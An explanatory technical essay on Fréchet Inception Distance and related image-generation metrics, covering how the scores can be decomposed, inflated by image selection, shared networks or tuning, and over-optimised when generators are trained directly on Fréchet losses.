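Suppose the real data has two independent features, each with standard deviation 1. The generator's average for the first feature is off by 1, and its standard deviation for the second is 0.5. The shifted average contributes 1² = 1 to the distance and the smaller standard deviation contributes (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, so 80% of the total of 1.25 comes from the shifted average. Along the two diagonals between the features, the contributions would be 0.625 each, which gives the same total but doesn't show that most of it comes from the shifted average. Lee and Kim therefore use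 the eigenvectors of M, the perpendicular directions that concentrate as much of the distance as possible in the first few.

Each contribution has one part from the difference in means and another from the difference in covariances. Because of the second part, FD(w) can be positive even when two distributions have the same mean and spread along w, if their features are correlated differently. Lee and Kim therefore also compare the means and spreads along each direction.

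### Why more sampling steps can worsen FID

More sampling steps reduce a diffusion model's numerical error. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, they also raise the average score from ImageReward, a network trained to predict which images people prefer. But they worsen FID measured against COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes.

Lee and Kim generated one image for each of 30,000 COCO captions. At 50 steps, the FID was 14.6, and one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24.0% of it. The next two accounted for 3.8% and 2.5%.

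To find out what the directions meant, they wrote 24 pairs of opposite descriptions, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. They used CLIP to find the COCO photographs that best fitted each description, and took the difference between the two groups' average Inception features as the concept's direction. They then approximated each main direction of M as a combination of a few concepts. For the top direction, simple composition had by far the largest weight, and the generated images were shifted 0.69 standard deviations towards simple pictures of single subjects. The second direction mixed brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor settings. Along it, the averages of the real and generated images agreed, but the generated images had only 56% of the real images' variance.

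Next, they followed the same directions through eight settings from 15 to 50 steps. For each point that FID rose, the top direction's contribution rose by 0.66, so two thirds of the increase came from images drifting further towards simple compositions. That shift grew from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations. The two thirds is a share of the net increase. The first 440 or so directions together accounted for 162% of that increase, and improvements along the remaining 1,600 offset the excess.

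The label "simple composition" is less certain than the arithmetic. The combination of concepts had a cosine of 0.74 with the top direction, where 1 would be a perfect match. The concept's own direction, which Lee and Kim built without using M, accounted for 39% of the increase, not 66%. The top direction is also almost identical to the difference between the two averages (cosine 0.99), so it may blend several faults that happen to occur together. However, the top direction in DINOv2's feature space also corresponded to simple composition, so the result is less likely to be an accident of Inception's features.

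The effect of more steps on FID depended on the reference photographs. Lee and Kim repeated the sweep with five other collections, using captions from each. The average generated image moved in a similar direction every time, but FID rose for COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, barely changed for a collection chosen for its aesthetic quality, and fell for two collections of faces. Real portraits have simple compositions, so this shift brought the generated images closer to them.

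A rise in FID on COCO is therefore no reason for a developer who wants attractive pictures to use fewer steps. For someone who needs images as cluttered as everyday scenes, the rise indicates a real fault, but using fewer steps would be a poor fix because most of the shift was already present at 15 steps. ImageReward is also a proxy, so it can't settle which of these purposes matters.

### The same method on videos and proteins

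The standard video score, the Fréchet Video Distance, uses features from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions, and responds only weakly to flicker. Lee and Kim distorted real clips by applying either the same blur to every frame or a different blur to each frame, which adds flicker. With I3D features, the ten main directions of the blur itself accounted for 66% of the flickering clips' distance from the originals, and the ten main directions of the flicker accounted for 27%. With features from another video network, VideoMAE-v2, the shares were 18% and 61%. The two sets of directions can overlap, so the shares need not add up to 100%. The VideoMAE-v2 features would be more useful to a developer who wants to fix flicker.

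The paper that introduced Protein FID, a Fréchet distance for protein structures, attributed generators' poor scores partly to a lack of beta sheets, a common shape in folded proteins. Lee and Kim decomposed the distance for 467 structures from the generator La-Proteina. Although 58% of the structures had no beta sheet, the direction between beta sheets and the other main shape, the alpha helix, accounted for only 5.5% of the distance. The top direction accounted for 66% and corresponded mainly to structures that were too regular, with too few loose stretches. Adding beta sheets might therefore improve the proteins without improving the score much.

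### When the breakdown becomes a target

In 2019, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared several versions of StyleGAN by plotting the precision and recall of many snapshots of each and keeping those that no other snapshot beat on both. Disabling one normalisation step unexpectedly raised recall, and the resulting model set a new FID record on its dataset. The discovery was useful, but a team that kept choosing versions by their recall would be optimising for recall.

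Recall would be easy to exploit, because a few generated images scattered far from the rest would have very large spheres around them, which may contain many real photographs that the model could never produce. The directional distance has a similar weakness. A developer could reduce the top contribution on COCO by adding words such as "busy" and "crowded" to every prompt, and FID might well fall even if the pictures became worse.

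## Finding out whether the score has already been optimised

A developer can lower FID without training on it, for instance by adding words to a prompt, and published scores may include similar gains. A reader can check whether a team selected which images to score, built a network related to the metric into its model, or tuned its settings to the metric, and whether the model copied its training images.

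### Selecting which images to score

Choosing among a model's outputs changes its FID without changing the model. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured this effect in their 2022 critique. They counted how many of 50,000 real photographs Inception assigned to each ImageNet class. They then generated images with StyleGAN2 and discarded any whose class had already reached its count from the real photographs. On faces, this lowered FID from 5.30 to 4.70.

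Their second experiment matched all the features at once. They generated 250,000 faces and gave each image i a weight wᵢ, which entered the average feature vector as

μg(w) = Σ wᵢfᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where fᵢ is the feature vector of image i. They weighted the covariance matrix in the same way. FID then depends on the weights, and they used gradient descent to find the weights that minimised it. Finally, they drew 50,000 of the images at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and computed the Fréchet distance with features from four networks.

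| Feature network | Random images | Reweighted images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (FID) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
| SwAV, trained without class labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | −12.7% |
| CLIP, trained on captioned images | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

The reweighted set looked much like the random one, although a real improvement of two thirds should be obvious in the faces. The tenth of the images with the largest weights and the tenth with the smallest contained realistic and distorted faces in roughly equal proportions, so the reweighting had not simply removed the failures.

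CLIP features might respond weakly to any change, which would also explain the fall of only 4.3%. However, in another comparison of face generators, the CLIP distance differed by about 40% and the difference in quality was visible.

KID fell by 87.5%, although nobody had optimised it. A version of KID with a kernel that compares all moments fell by 88.1%. Changing the distance formula therefore gives little protection if the features stay the same.

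Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did not recommend reweighting as a way to improve a model, and a published score is unlikely to depend on anything so extreme. But they suspect a milder form of the problem when developers use an ImageNet classifier to filter the training data or to guide sampling. If the model is public, a reader can generate new images without filtering and compute both FID and the CLIP distance. If the filter improves FID a lot but barely changes the CLIP distance, most of the gain probably comes from matching ImageNet classes.

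### Networks shared by the model and the metric

A model can benefit from the same weakness without anyone intending it. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator takes features from EfficientNet as input, and EfficientNet is a network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. Training therefore pushes the generator to match real images in features closely tied to ImageNet classes, and FID depends heavily on those classes.

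Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared versions of Projected FastGAN and StyleGAN2 that had roughly equal FID and similar recall on faces. Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted, and its CLIP distance was much higher. A preference study by Projected FastGAN's developers had already found its faces worse and less varied than StyleGAN2's, despite its good FID. ImageNet pretraining may still be useful because it makes GANs train much faster, but it makes FID unreliable for judging the result. The usual versions of KID, precision and recall also rely on ImageNet classifiers, so they cannot provide an independent check on FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues advise confirming any improvement with features from a network that was not trained on ImageNet.

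DINOv2 has become a common choice for this, but developers now also use it in training. *Align & Invert* (2025) explains that a technique called REPA aligns a diffusion model's internal representations with DINOv2 features, and *REPA-G* (2026) describes DINOv2 as widely used for such alignment.

A diffusion model can also depend on DINO features through its autoencoder, even if its own training loss does not use them. The autoencoder is the network that compresses images into the smaller representation in which many diffusion models work. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 autoencoders. Four of them include alignment with DINO features in their training, and a fifth, RAE, uses a DINO network as its encoder.

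Nobody appears to have tested directly whether this makes DINOv2 scores too favourable, but published scores give some indirect evidence. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, computed Fréchet distances from the ImageNet training set in six feature spaces. They divided each distance by the corresponding distance for 50,000 validation photographs, so a ratio of 1 means generated images are as close to the training set as the validation photographs are. The first two models in the table do not use this kind of alignment, and the other three do.

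| Generator | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | 1.26 | 2.02 | 7.89 | 5.62 | 16.14 | 17.69 |
| MAR-H | 0.93 | 0.95 | 4.95 | 3.71 | 10.07 | 13.02 |
| SiT with REPA | 0.85 | 1.22 | 4.27 | 3.85 | 9.87 | 12.65 |
| REPA-E | 0.70 | 1.28 | 2.44 | 2.52 | 5.04 | 6.28 |
| RAE | 0.69 | 1.79 | 2.11 | 3.30 | 3.79 | 7.87 |

Adding REPA to SiT lowers the DINOv2 ratio by 46%, more than any other. The other five ratios also fall, by 28% to 40%, so much of the improvement is probably real. (REPA may not deserve all the credit, because the two models also used guidance differently.)

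The comparison with MAR-H is more worrying. SiT with REPA has a 14% lower ratio than MAR-H on DINOv2, but only 2% lower on SigLIP and 3% lower on CLIP, and it is behind on ConvNeXt and MAE. Someone who saw only the DINOv2 score would overestimate SiT's advantage. The results for RAE are harder to interpret. It beats REPA-E on DINOv2 and loses to it on CLIP, as one would expect if DINOv2 favoured RAE, but its lead is even larger on SigLIP.

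These models differ in several ways, so the table cannot isolate the effect of sharing a network. A direct test would repeat the FastGAN comparison by taking an aligned and an unaligned model with equal DINOv2 distances and asking people which images look more realistic. The human judgements that Stein and colleagues used to support DINOv2 do not answer this, because their study excluded models trained on any outside data. For now, a good DINOv2 score for an aligned model needs support from human judgements or from a network that played no part in training.

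### Settings tuned to the score

Developers often choose a model's sampling settings by FID. *TraceSampler* (2026), a method for generating images in few steps, is a typical example. Its developers chose the final configuration mainly by FID and used the Inception Score and the error in the sampling path as diagnostics. One setting followed the reference path more closely, but they rejected it because its FID and Inception Score were slightly worse.

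Zhang, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimize Your Sampling*, automated the search for settings with Bayesian optimisation. The method fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far, uses it to predict the scores of untried settings and the uncertainty of those predictions, and chooses what to try next from both. They applied it to six sizes of EDM2, a family of diffusion models trained on ImageNet. They tuned the range and spacing of noise levels used in sampling, the guidance strength, and the length over which EDM2 averages its network weights during training. They scored each trial by the FID of 8,192 images.

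Tuning improved FID by between 3.57% and 7.00%, even though the default settings already came from a grid search. Several of the tuned settings ended up at the edge of the range that Zhang and colleagues had allowed.

| Setting | Default | After tuning | Models at a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest noise level | 80 | 20 in five models, 22.1 in one | 5 of 6 |
| Lowest noise level | 0.002 | 0.01 in five models, 0.0001 in one | 6 of 6 |
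| Guidance strength | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.5 to 1.8 in the three smaller models, 1.0 (none) in the three larger | 3 of 6 |

If the best setting lies at a limit of the search range, a wider range might have given a lower FID. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the best maximum noise level may be below 20 and that the default is much too high. They may be right, but the same pattern could appear if the new settings harmed the images in ways that FID does not detect.

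Their human study does not help decide between these explanations because nobody rated the EDM2 images, so it is unclear whether the lower FIDs of those images correspond to better pictures. The 58 participants compared Stable Diffusion XL images made with the default sampling steps to images made with steps tuned on a score that predicts human preferences. They preferred the tuned version on quality, with a win rate of 70.6%.

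For a single EDM2 network, a gain of 3.57% is well above the sampling noise of about 0.4% in the SiT experiment. But comparisons between methods can mislead if a team tunes its own model this way and runs a competitor's at default settings, because tuning alone could produce a gap as large as the 3.6% needed for significance between single training runs. Each method should therefore get the same search, with the same number of trials, and the report should include the scores at default settings.

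On some tasks, tuning to FID selects worse images. When Lee and Kim raised the guidance strength of Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward improved while FID on COCO steadily worsened. A developer who minimised FID over that range would choose the weakest guidance and get the lowest ImageReward. Lee and Kim also cite an earlier study in which tuning a sampler for the lowest FID could result in the worst individual image quality.

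This also affects claims that a faster sampler preserves quality. Developers often accept a faster method if its FID is no worse, but Lee and Kim point out that individual images may have deteriorated. For example, Zhang and colleagues' tuned five-step version of DeepFloyd, a text-to-image model, had a better COCO FID than the default 50-step version (25.7 against 27.7) but a lower predicted preference score (0.252 against 0.267).

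Tuning to a DINOv2 distance also means choosing between realism and variety. In the study by Stein and colleagues, images from the diffusion model DiT fooled people more often with strong guidance than with weak guidance, but their DINOv2 distance was worse because they were less varied.

Selection can also begin before anyone trains the diffusion model. Developers often judge an autoencoder by its reconstruction FID, which compares original photographs with the autoencoder's reconstructions. Xu and colleagues trained diffusion models with their 13 autoencoders and found almost no correlation between reconstruction FID and the FID of the generated images (−0.15 to −0.04). Autoencoders that reproduced pixels more accurately tended to give generated images with a higher, and therefore worse, FID (correlations of about 0.8).

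Xu and colleagues attribute this to how an autoencoder arranges its compressed images. Keeping different images far apart makes them easier to reconstruct, but points between them may then decode to unrealistic pictures, and diffusion models tend to generate such in-between points. Xu and colleagues therefore took the midpoint between each compressed image and its nearest neighbour, decoded it, and computed the FID of the results. This score correlated with the final FID at 0.82 to 0.89. Choosing an autoencoder by this score is a much better way to get a low FID, so it also adds to the optimisation pressure on FID.

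### Copies of the training images

For ImageNet, researchers normally compute FID against the training set, and the formula does not penalise copying. A program that returned random training images would match the means and covariances of that set, so its FID would be close to zero apart from the bias caused by a limited sample.

One precaution is to use reference images the model has never seen. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) did this for face generators trained on only 2,048 images, comparing 10,000 generated faces with 10,000 held-out photographs. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports FID against both training and test images.

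A model that copies a small training set should score noticeably worse against held-out images than against its training images, because a small set does not represent the full variety of real images. This check is weak when the training set is large. Copies of a million photographs are as realistic and varied as new ones, so they would score well against either set.

Finding copies then requires a direct search. Stein and colleagues compared all their generated images with the training images, pixel by pixel. Plain pixel distance is misleading because a picture of an empty sky is close to many others, so they divided the distance to the nearest training image by the average distance to a group of near neighbours. This calibrated distance is low for a copy, which is much closer to one training image than to the others.

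Most models produced exact copies on CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures with many duplicates. The search found no conclusive pixel-level copies on the three collections of larger images, though it did find some looser copies, with the same content but different pixels, on ImageNet and the bedroom photographs. These made up less than 0.5% of the images from one version of DiT. The study could not rule out images assembled from parts of several training images, and its 2023 results may not hold for newer, larger models.

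Automated scores for copying were unreliable. Stein and colleagues tested two of them by replacing the training set with test images, which the models could not have memorised. A score that measured copying should have changed sharply, but both barely changed. They were probably responding to realism and lack of variety instead. A third score agreed poorly with the number of copies found. Stein and colleagues recommend searching directly for generated images that match a training image and reporting their share, although the search takes a lot of work and needs tuning.

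### Scores better than those of real photographs

A useful check on any FID is the score that real photographs get under the same conditions. Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 1.68 between the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and the training set. Several published generators score lower, including SiT with REPA at 1.42, RAE at 1.16 and BAR-L at 1.01.

If the validation and training photographs come from the same distribution, a perfect generator would also score about 1.68. A score of 1.01 therefore means that the generated images' Inception features match the average and covariance of this training set more closely than those of new photographs do, not that the images are more realistic than photographs.

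Other feature networks still show a large gap. For BAR-L, the ratio to the validation photographs is 0.61 with Inception features, but 3.29 with DINOv2, 5.98 with CLIP and 6.60 with SigLIP. Because the formula gives a squared distance, a ratio of 4 corresponds to twice the distance from the training set, although Yang and colleagues interpret a ratio of 2 that way.

People also notice a gap between generated images and real photographs. Yang and colleagues showed participants two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and asked which had higher visual fidelity. The generator that did best against real photographs was a model they had further trained on Fréchet distances, with an FID of 0.77, but participants still chose the real photographs more often.

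The study was small, with 17 participants and 2,929 votes across all its comparisons, and one bad image in a grid of nine may have decided some votes. All the generators also used the settings that gave the best FID, and people might have preferred images made with other settings. Still, the result contradicts any claim that an FID below 1.68 means the images are as good as photographs. Below that level, a further fall in FID is very weak evidence of better images.

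### Questions to ask of a reported score

- Did the team score every image the model produced, or only a selection?
- Did the model, its autoencoder or any data filter use the metric's feature network, or one trained for a similar task?
- Which score guided the choice of checkpoint and settings, did competing methods get the same amount of tuning, and did any setting end at the limit of its range?
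- Do the reference images include the training set, and how many copies did a direct search find?
- What do held-out real images score with the same code and the same number of images?
- Does the improvement also appear in human judgements, or in a metric that played no part in training, tuning or selection?

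## Using the metric as the training loss

Tuning a sampler's settings on FID lowers the score by a few per cent. Gradient descent can lower the score much further because it can change every pixel of an image or every parameter of a generator. In some experiments this has produced generators whose images people prefer, but in others it has produced noise that gets an excellent score.

### Optimising pixels without a generator

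When Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score, they warned that optimising it would produce adversarial examples. Barratt and Sharma showed how easily this happens in *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018). The score rewards confident classifications spread evenly over all the classes. Barratt and Sharma therefore started from random pixels, picked a class and took 100 small steps, each moving every pixel in the direction that raised the classifier's probability for that class. They repeated this for each class.

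The finished images scored 986 out of a possible 1,000, while real ImageNet photographs scored 63 to 66 across the versions of Inception tested. When the optimisation started from a GAN's output instead of random pixels, the images reached 900 but looked no more natural than the GAN's originals. The paper predicted a slower drift in the same direction if researchers kept using the score to choose models.

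A one-dimensional example shows why the best-scoring images look nothing like the data. Suppose the data fall into two classes, with bell curves centred on −1 and +1. The further a value lies from zero, the higher the probability the classifier assigns to its more likely class. The generator that maximises this score therefore produces values as far from zero as possible, where there are hardly any data.

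The same trick works on FID, even though FID compares generated images with real ones. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues started from noise and adjusted each image until its Inception features were close to those of one particular ImageNet photograph. The results still looked like noise, but their FID from ImageNet was only 1.05. The researchers also raised the FID of real photographs from 0 to 7,929 by making changes too slight for anyone to notice.

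Chen optimised 512 noise images to match only the mean and covariance of a reference set, not individual photographs. Their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for held-out photographs, which was high because the sample was small. In another of Chen's tests, on small photographs, the FID between two sets of real photographs was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000.

The noise images avoided this small-sample penalty because Chen fitted them to the same reference set used for scoring, including its chance features. The comparison therefore exaggerates their advantage over photographs, but it still shows how good a score noise can reach. KID, which Chen did not use in the optimisation, was practically zero for both the noise and the photographs.

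Nothing in these experiments kept the images close to natural ones. Chen's 512 images contain 6.3 million pixel values, all free to change, while a mean and covariance in Inception's feature space contain about 2.1 million distinct numbers. Generators also have enough freedom to match them, since even a small one may have 100 million parameters. But a pretrained generator starts out producing recognisable pictures, and changing any parameter affects many of them at once.

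### FID as an extra loss for GANs

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, made it practical to train GANs on FID. The main obstacle was the matrix square root in FID's formula, which took about 10 seconds to compute at every training step. FID uses only the trace of that square root, which equals the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of ΣrΣg. With a batch of 128 generated images, at most 127 of these eigenvalues are nonzero, and they can be computed from a 128 by 128 matrix. Their algorithm, FastFID, cut the time per step from 12 seconds to 0.23, which saves about 13 days over 100,000 steps.

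In one experiment, three kinds of GAN were trained three times each with the FID of each batch added to the generator's usual loss, scaled so that the two parts had the same size. FID against validation photographs fell from 21.8 to 11.5 for SNGAN on small photographs, from 15.7 to 11.0 for DCGAN on celebrity faces, and from 129.5 to 97.6 for SAGAN on ImageNet. SNGAN's 11.5 was better than the 13.4 and 14.7 published for two newer GANs with better architectures and training methods.

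Mathiasen and Hvilshøj tested whether the pictures also improved by taking a pretrained BigGAN, removing its discriminator and training the first two layers of the generator on FID alone. A bird without a beak gained something like a beak, and a headless dog gained ears, eyes or a head. Some dogs got two heads. The first term of the Fréchet formula compares averages over the whole set, so an extra head on one dog can offset a missing head on another.

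Results were worse for Glow, a model without a discriminator, which produced images with unrealistic artifacts when trained on FID and log-likelihood together. SNGAN also developed artifacts when Mathiasen and Hvilshøj removed its discriminator after 1,000 steps and continued training with FID alone. They suspect that the discriminator normally detects and penalises such artifacts. They also asked researchers to mark any model trained on FID, so that nobody unknowingly compares its score with those of other models.

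### How FD-loss works

Single batches are too small for improving an already good generator by training on FID. In Chen's test, even 2,000 real photographs can have an FID of 24, whereas the generators Yang and colleagues wanted to improve started at about 2 to 4. The FID estimated from N images also includes the term Tr(Σg)/N, which training can reduce by making the images less varied. One of these generators, pMF-B, turns noise into an ImageNet picture in a single pass through the network. Training it on the FID of separate batches of 1,024 images worsened its FID from 3.31 to 3.84. The GANs of 2020 had improved with even smaller batches, probably because they started from much higher FIDs and kept their discriminators.

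FD-loss, a method Yang and colleagues published in April 2026, uses many images to estimate the distance but computes gradients for only a few at a time.

1. Compute the mean μr and covariance Σr of the real features once. Training uses no real images after this.
2. Generate 50,000 images with the starting model. Store their average feature vector μ and the average M of the products ffᵀ, where f is the feature vector of one image.
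3. Generate a batch of 1,024 new images and compute the same two averages for the batch.
4. Mix the batch into the stored averages with a small weight: μ becomes βμ + (1 − β)μbatch, and M changes in the same way. With β = 0.999, the new batch contributes 0.1%. The covariance is Σg = M − μμᵀ.
5. Compute the Fréchet distance and adjust the generator to reduce it. The older part of the averages counts as a constant, so only the current 1,024 images carry gradients.
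6. Return to step 3.

With a single feature, the gradient shows what this does to each picture. If x is the feature value of one image in a batch of B images, then

∂FD/∂x = (2(1 − β)/B) · [ (μ − μr) + (σ − σr)(x − μ)/σ ]

where σ and σr are the standard deviations of the generated and real features. Training moves x in the opposite direction. Suppose the generated images have mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.8, and the real ones 0 and 1. An image at 0.2 then moves down, an image at −0.6 moves down twice as fast, and an image at 1.0 stays where it is. The average falls and the spread widens, as it should. The expression in square brackets is the distance from x to the point where the cheapest plan for turning one bell curve into the other would place it. Because μ and σ describe the stored population, a batch that happens to have the opposite fault still moves in the right direction.

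Yang and colleagues also tried storing the features of recent images in a queue. With 50,000 images, FID fell to 0.89. With 500,000, many of the stored features came from much earlier versions of the generator, and FID rose to 1.22. That was still far better than the original 3.31, but the average over six feature spaces was worse than before training.

### Results in six feature spaces

Yang and colleagues summarise their results with FDr⁶. For each of six networks, they divide the generator's Fréchet distance by that of real validation photographs, then average the six ratios, so validation photographs score 1. The networks include Inception, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt, a newer network that, like Inception, learned from ImageNet labels. The others are MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP and CLIP, which learned from captioned images.

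The table shows pMF-B after training on different feature spaces. None of these runs used CLIP.

| Feature spaces in the loss | FID | FDr⁶ | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 8.46 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP and Inception | 0.89 | 5.95 | 13.75 |
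| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |

Training on Inception features cut FID by 76% but the CLIP ratio by only 10%. Training on SigLIP features more than doubled FID but cut the CLIP ratio by 53%. A team choosing models by FID would have rejected the SigLIP version as worse than the starting model, although Yang and colleagues found that its objects had better structure than the Inception version's.

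To combine feature spaces, the training loss divides the distance in each space by its current value, which is treated as a constant when computing gradients. Otherwise the spaces with the largest distances would dominate the loss. Training on SigLIP, Inception and MAE together gave the best FDr⁶ and CLIP ratio in the table, and an FID nearly as low as that from training on Inception alone.

FDr⁶ somewhat overstates how good these models are because it includes the spaces they trained on. It also gives some networks much more influence than others. The SigLIP and CLIP ratios make up two thirds of the starting model's total, so FDr⁶ can fall a long way while other ratios rise, as the Inception and ConvNeXt ratios did in the SigLIP run.

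The CLIP ratio is a fairer test, but CLIP and SigLIP both learned from captions, so a model trained on SigLIP may have an advantage on CLIP. Inception and ConvNeXt show a similar relationship, since apart from Inception, ConvNeXt was the only single space that improved FID when used in training. DINOv2 learned from neither captions nor labels, and training on the three spaces together reduced its ratio from 10.13 to 4.65, which suggests that much of the improvement was real.

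Some of the improvement was in variety. In a longer run with the three spaces, pMF-B's recall rose from 0.52 to 0.64 and its precision fell from 0.81 to 0.77. Validation photographs have a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.75, so the model moved towards the real data on both measures. However, a user who wants only clean pictures gains less than the FID suggests.

The best evidence that the pictures improved is a human preference test. Yang and colleagues showed participants grids of pictures that a generator made from the same initial noise before and after training. For all three families of generator tested, participants preferred the version trained on the three spaces together. Participants didn't judge the versions trained on Inception alone, so the claim that those look better than the starting model but worse than the others rests on the researchers' own inspection of samples.

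### Fréchet hacking

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call it "Fréchet hacking" when the distances being optimised keep falling during training while the pictures, or the distances in other feature spaces, stop improving or get worse. In their simplest demonstration, they left the generator, pMF-B, unchanged and learned a single noise pattern to add to its pictures, solely to lower FID. The pattern left visible high-frequency artifacts but reduced FID from 3.31 to 2.56, a 23% reduction that is many times larger than the gaps between published methods.

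One metric can also improve while another worsens during training. Gao, Zhou and colleagues trained JiT-B, a different ImageNet generator, on Inception features alone. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception distance fell by 29.4% while its CLIP distance rose by 8.5%. A developer tracking only FID would have seen rapid progress and continued training.

Yang and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case by training pMF-B on Inception-based scores, including the Inception Score itself, at 100 times the usual learning rate. The model reached an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for validation photographs measured with their code, and its FID of 2.09 was still better than the starting model's. But its pictures had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours, and its FDr⁶ rose from 13.70 to 50.66. They had repeatedly seen similar models in early experiments, some with an FID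 as low as 0.9, which was one reason they began to evaluate in several feature spaces.

The rise and later fall in quality resembles over-optimisation curves for language models, but nobody has yet measured such a curve for FD-loss with human judgements at each stage.

### A feature space that changes with the generator

Adding more fixed networks to the loss leaves fewer blind spots, but those that remain stay in the same place throughout training. Gao, Zhou and colleagues therefore added a network that keeps changing. Their method, also called AdvFD, keeps the loss on SigLIP, Inception and MAE and adds the Fréchet distance in the feature space of a second copy of Inception, whose weights can change. Training alternates between two updates:

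- The generator changes to reduce all the distances.
- The extra network changes to increase the distance between real and generated images in its own feature space, which exposes differences that the fixed networks may miss.

This resembles a GAN, except that the adversarial network learns a feature space instead of a score for each image. Bińkowski and colleagues had retrained their features alongside the generator for a similar reason.

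The extra network could cheat by making all its features larger. Doubling every feature quadruples the Fréchet distance without revealing any new difference between the images. To prevent this, AdvFD whitens the features:

z = (f − μr) Σr^(−½)

Here f is a feature vector written as a row, and μr and Σr are the mean and covariance of the real features in the extra network's current feature space. Whitening gives the real features zero mean and identity covariance. With one feature, this means measuring differences in standard deviations of the real data, so doubling the feature doesn't change them, although in practice the scale cancels only approximately. Without whitening, JiT-B's FID rose to 10.69.

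Compared with FD-loss, AdvFD lowered the average ratio over ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which the loss did not include, by 29% to 41% for three sizes of JiT. For the two larger sizes of pMF, the reduction was only 6% and 7%, perhaps partly because FD-loss had left pMF with less to correct.

AdvFD takes longer per step, so Gao, Zhou and colleagues also ran FD-loss for extra steps to match AdvFD's total time. In another comparison, they kept the extra network but froze it. This table's averages over the three training spaces are derived from the published FDr⁶ and held-out averages.

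| Training of JiT-B | FID | Average over the three training spaces | Average over the three held-out spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss | 1.00 | 2.6 | 8.45 |
| FD-loss, extra steps | 1.71 | 6.8 | 8.63 |
| Extra network, frozen | 1.62 | 13.3 | 8.71 |
| AdvFD | 0.79 | 1.8 | 6.03 |

Optimisation seems to have broken down in the second and third rows, perhaps because the learning rate was unsuitable or the terms of the loss conflicted. The paper instead takes the second row as evidence that optimising the same fixed targets for longer is not enough. But the extra steps mostly worsened results in the spaces that the loss was supposed to improve, while the held-out average hardly moved. Fréchet hacking would have improved those spaces and worsened the held-out average. A developer might not notice the breakdown from the loss itself, because each distance is divided by its own current value, which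 keeps each term near 1 even when the distance grows. It is therefore important to record the raw distances as well.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the remedy only on 256×256 ImageNet images and that it requires more compute for training. It also needs careful tuning. With twice the chosen weight on the extra network, FDr⁶ was 5.46, hardly better than the 5.53 of FD-loss. Starting the extra network from random weights improved FID but made FDr⁶ slightly worse.

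Their evaluation uses automatic scores and sample pictures, with no human votes. The weight they chose for JiT also had the best held-out average, so that average may have influenced the choice. Choosing among a few weights could not plausibly explain gains of 29% to 41%, but it could explain part of a 6% gain.

A discriminator did not work as well here as it had in the GAN experiments of 2020. Adding one that scores small patches of each picture lowered JiT-B's FID from 1.00 to 0.90 but raised the held-out average from 8.45 to 8.90. Alfarra and colleagues suggest a different defence, computing FID with a version of Inception trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. They found this metric harder to manipulate through the pixels. But they proposed it for evaluation, and training a generator on it for many steps could still exploit other weaknesses.

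### Starting model, step size and reference images

The same loss can improve one generator and harm another. Yang and colleagues trained pMF, iMF and JiT in several sizes, once on Inception alone and once on the three spaces together. Every trained model in this table has an FID between 0.72 and 1.00.

| Generator | FDr⁶ before training | After training on Inception | After training on three spaces |
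|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-B | 13.70 | 10.66 | 3.50 |
| iMF-B | 15.29 | 11.34 | 5.56 |
| JiT-B | 15.65 | 22.48 | 5.53 |
| pMF-H | 6.87 | 4.86 | 1.89 |
| iMF-XL | 8.39 | 6.01 | 2.45 |
| JiT-H | 7.66 | 10.18 | 2.65 |

Training on Inception features alone improved FDr⁶ for pMF and iMF but worsened it for JiT. pMF and iMF already made good pictures in one pass. JiT normally needs 200 passes, and its figures before FD-loss training were measured with all 200, so the training had to turn it into a one-pass generator. Before FD-loss training, JiT-L has an FID of 292 and an FDr⁶ of 215 in one pass. Training on Inception features alone lowered its FID to 0.77, but Yang and colleagues noticed artifacts in some pictures. Training on the three feature spaces together gave the one-pass JiT-L an FDr⁶ of 3.29, compared with 10.73 for the original with 200 passes.

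The learning rate may explain part of the result, along with the starting model, because Yang and colleagues used a rate ten times as high for JiT as for the other two families. The stress test with a learning rate 100 times too high also ended badly. A fair test would train all the families at several learning rates and compare them after the same fall in FID. Until someone does this, developers have reason to be cautious about both high learning rates and generators whose initial images are poor, especially when the loss uses only one feature space.

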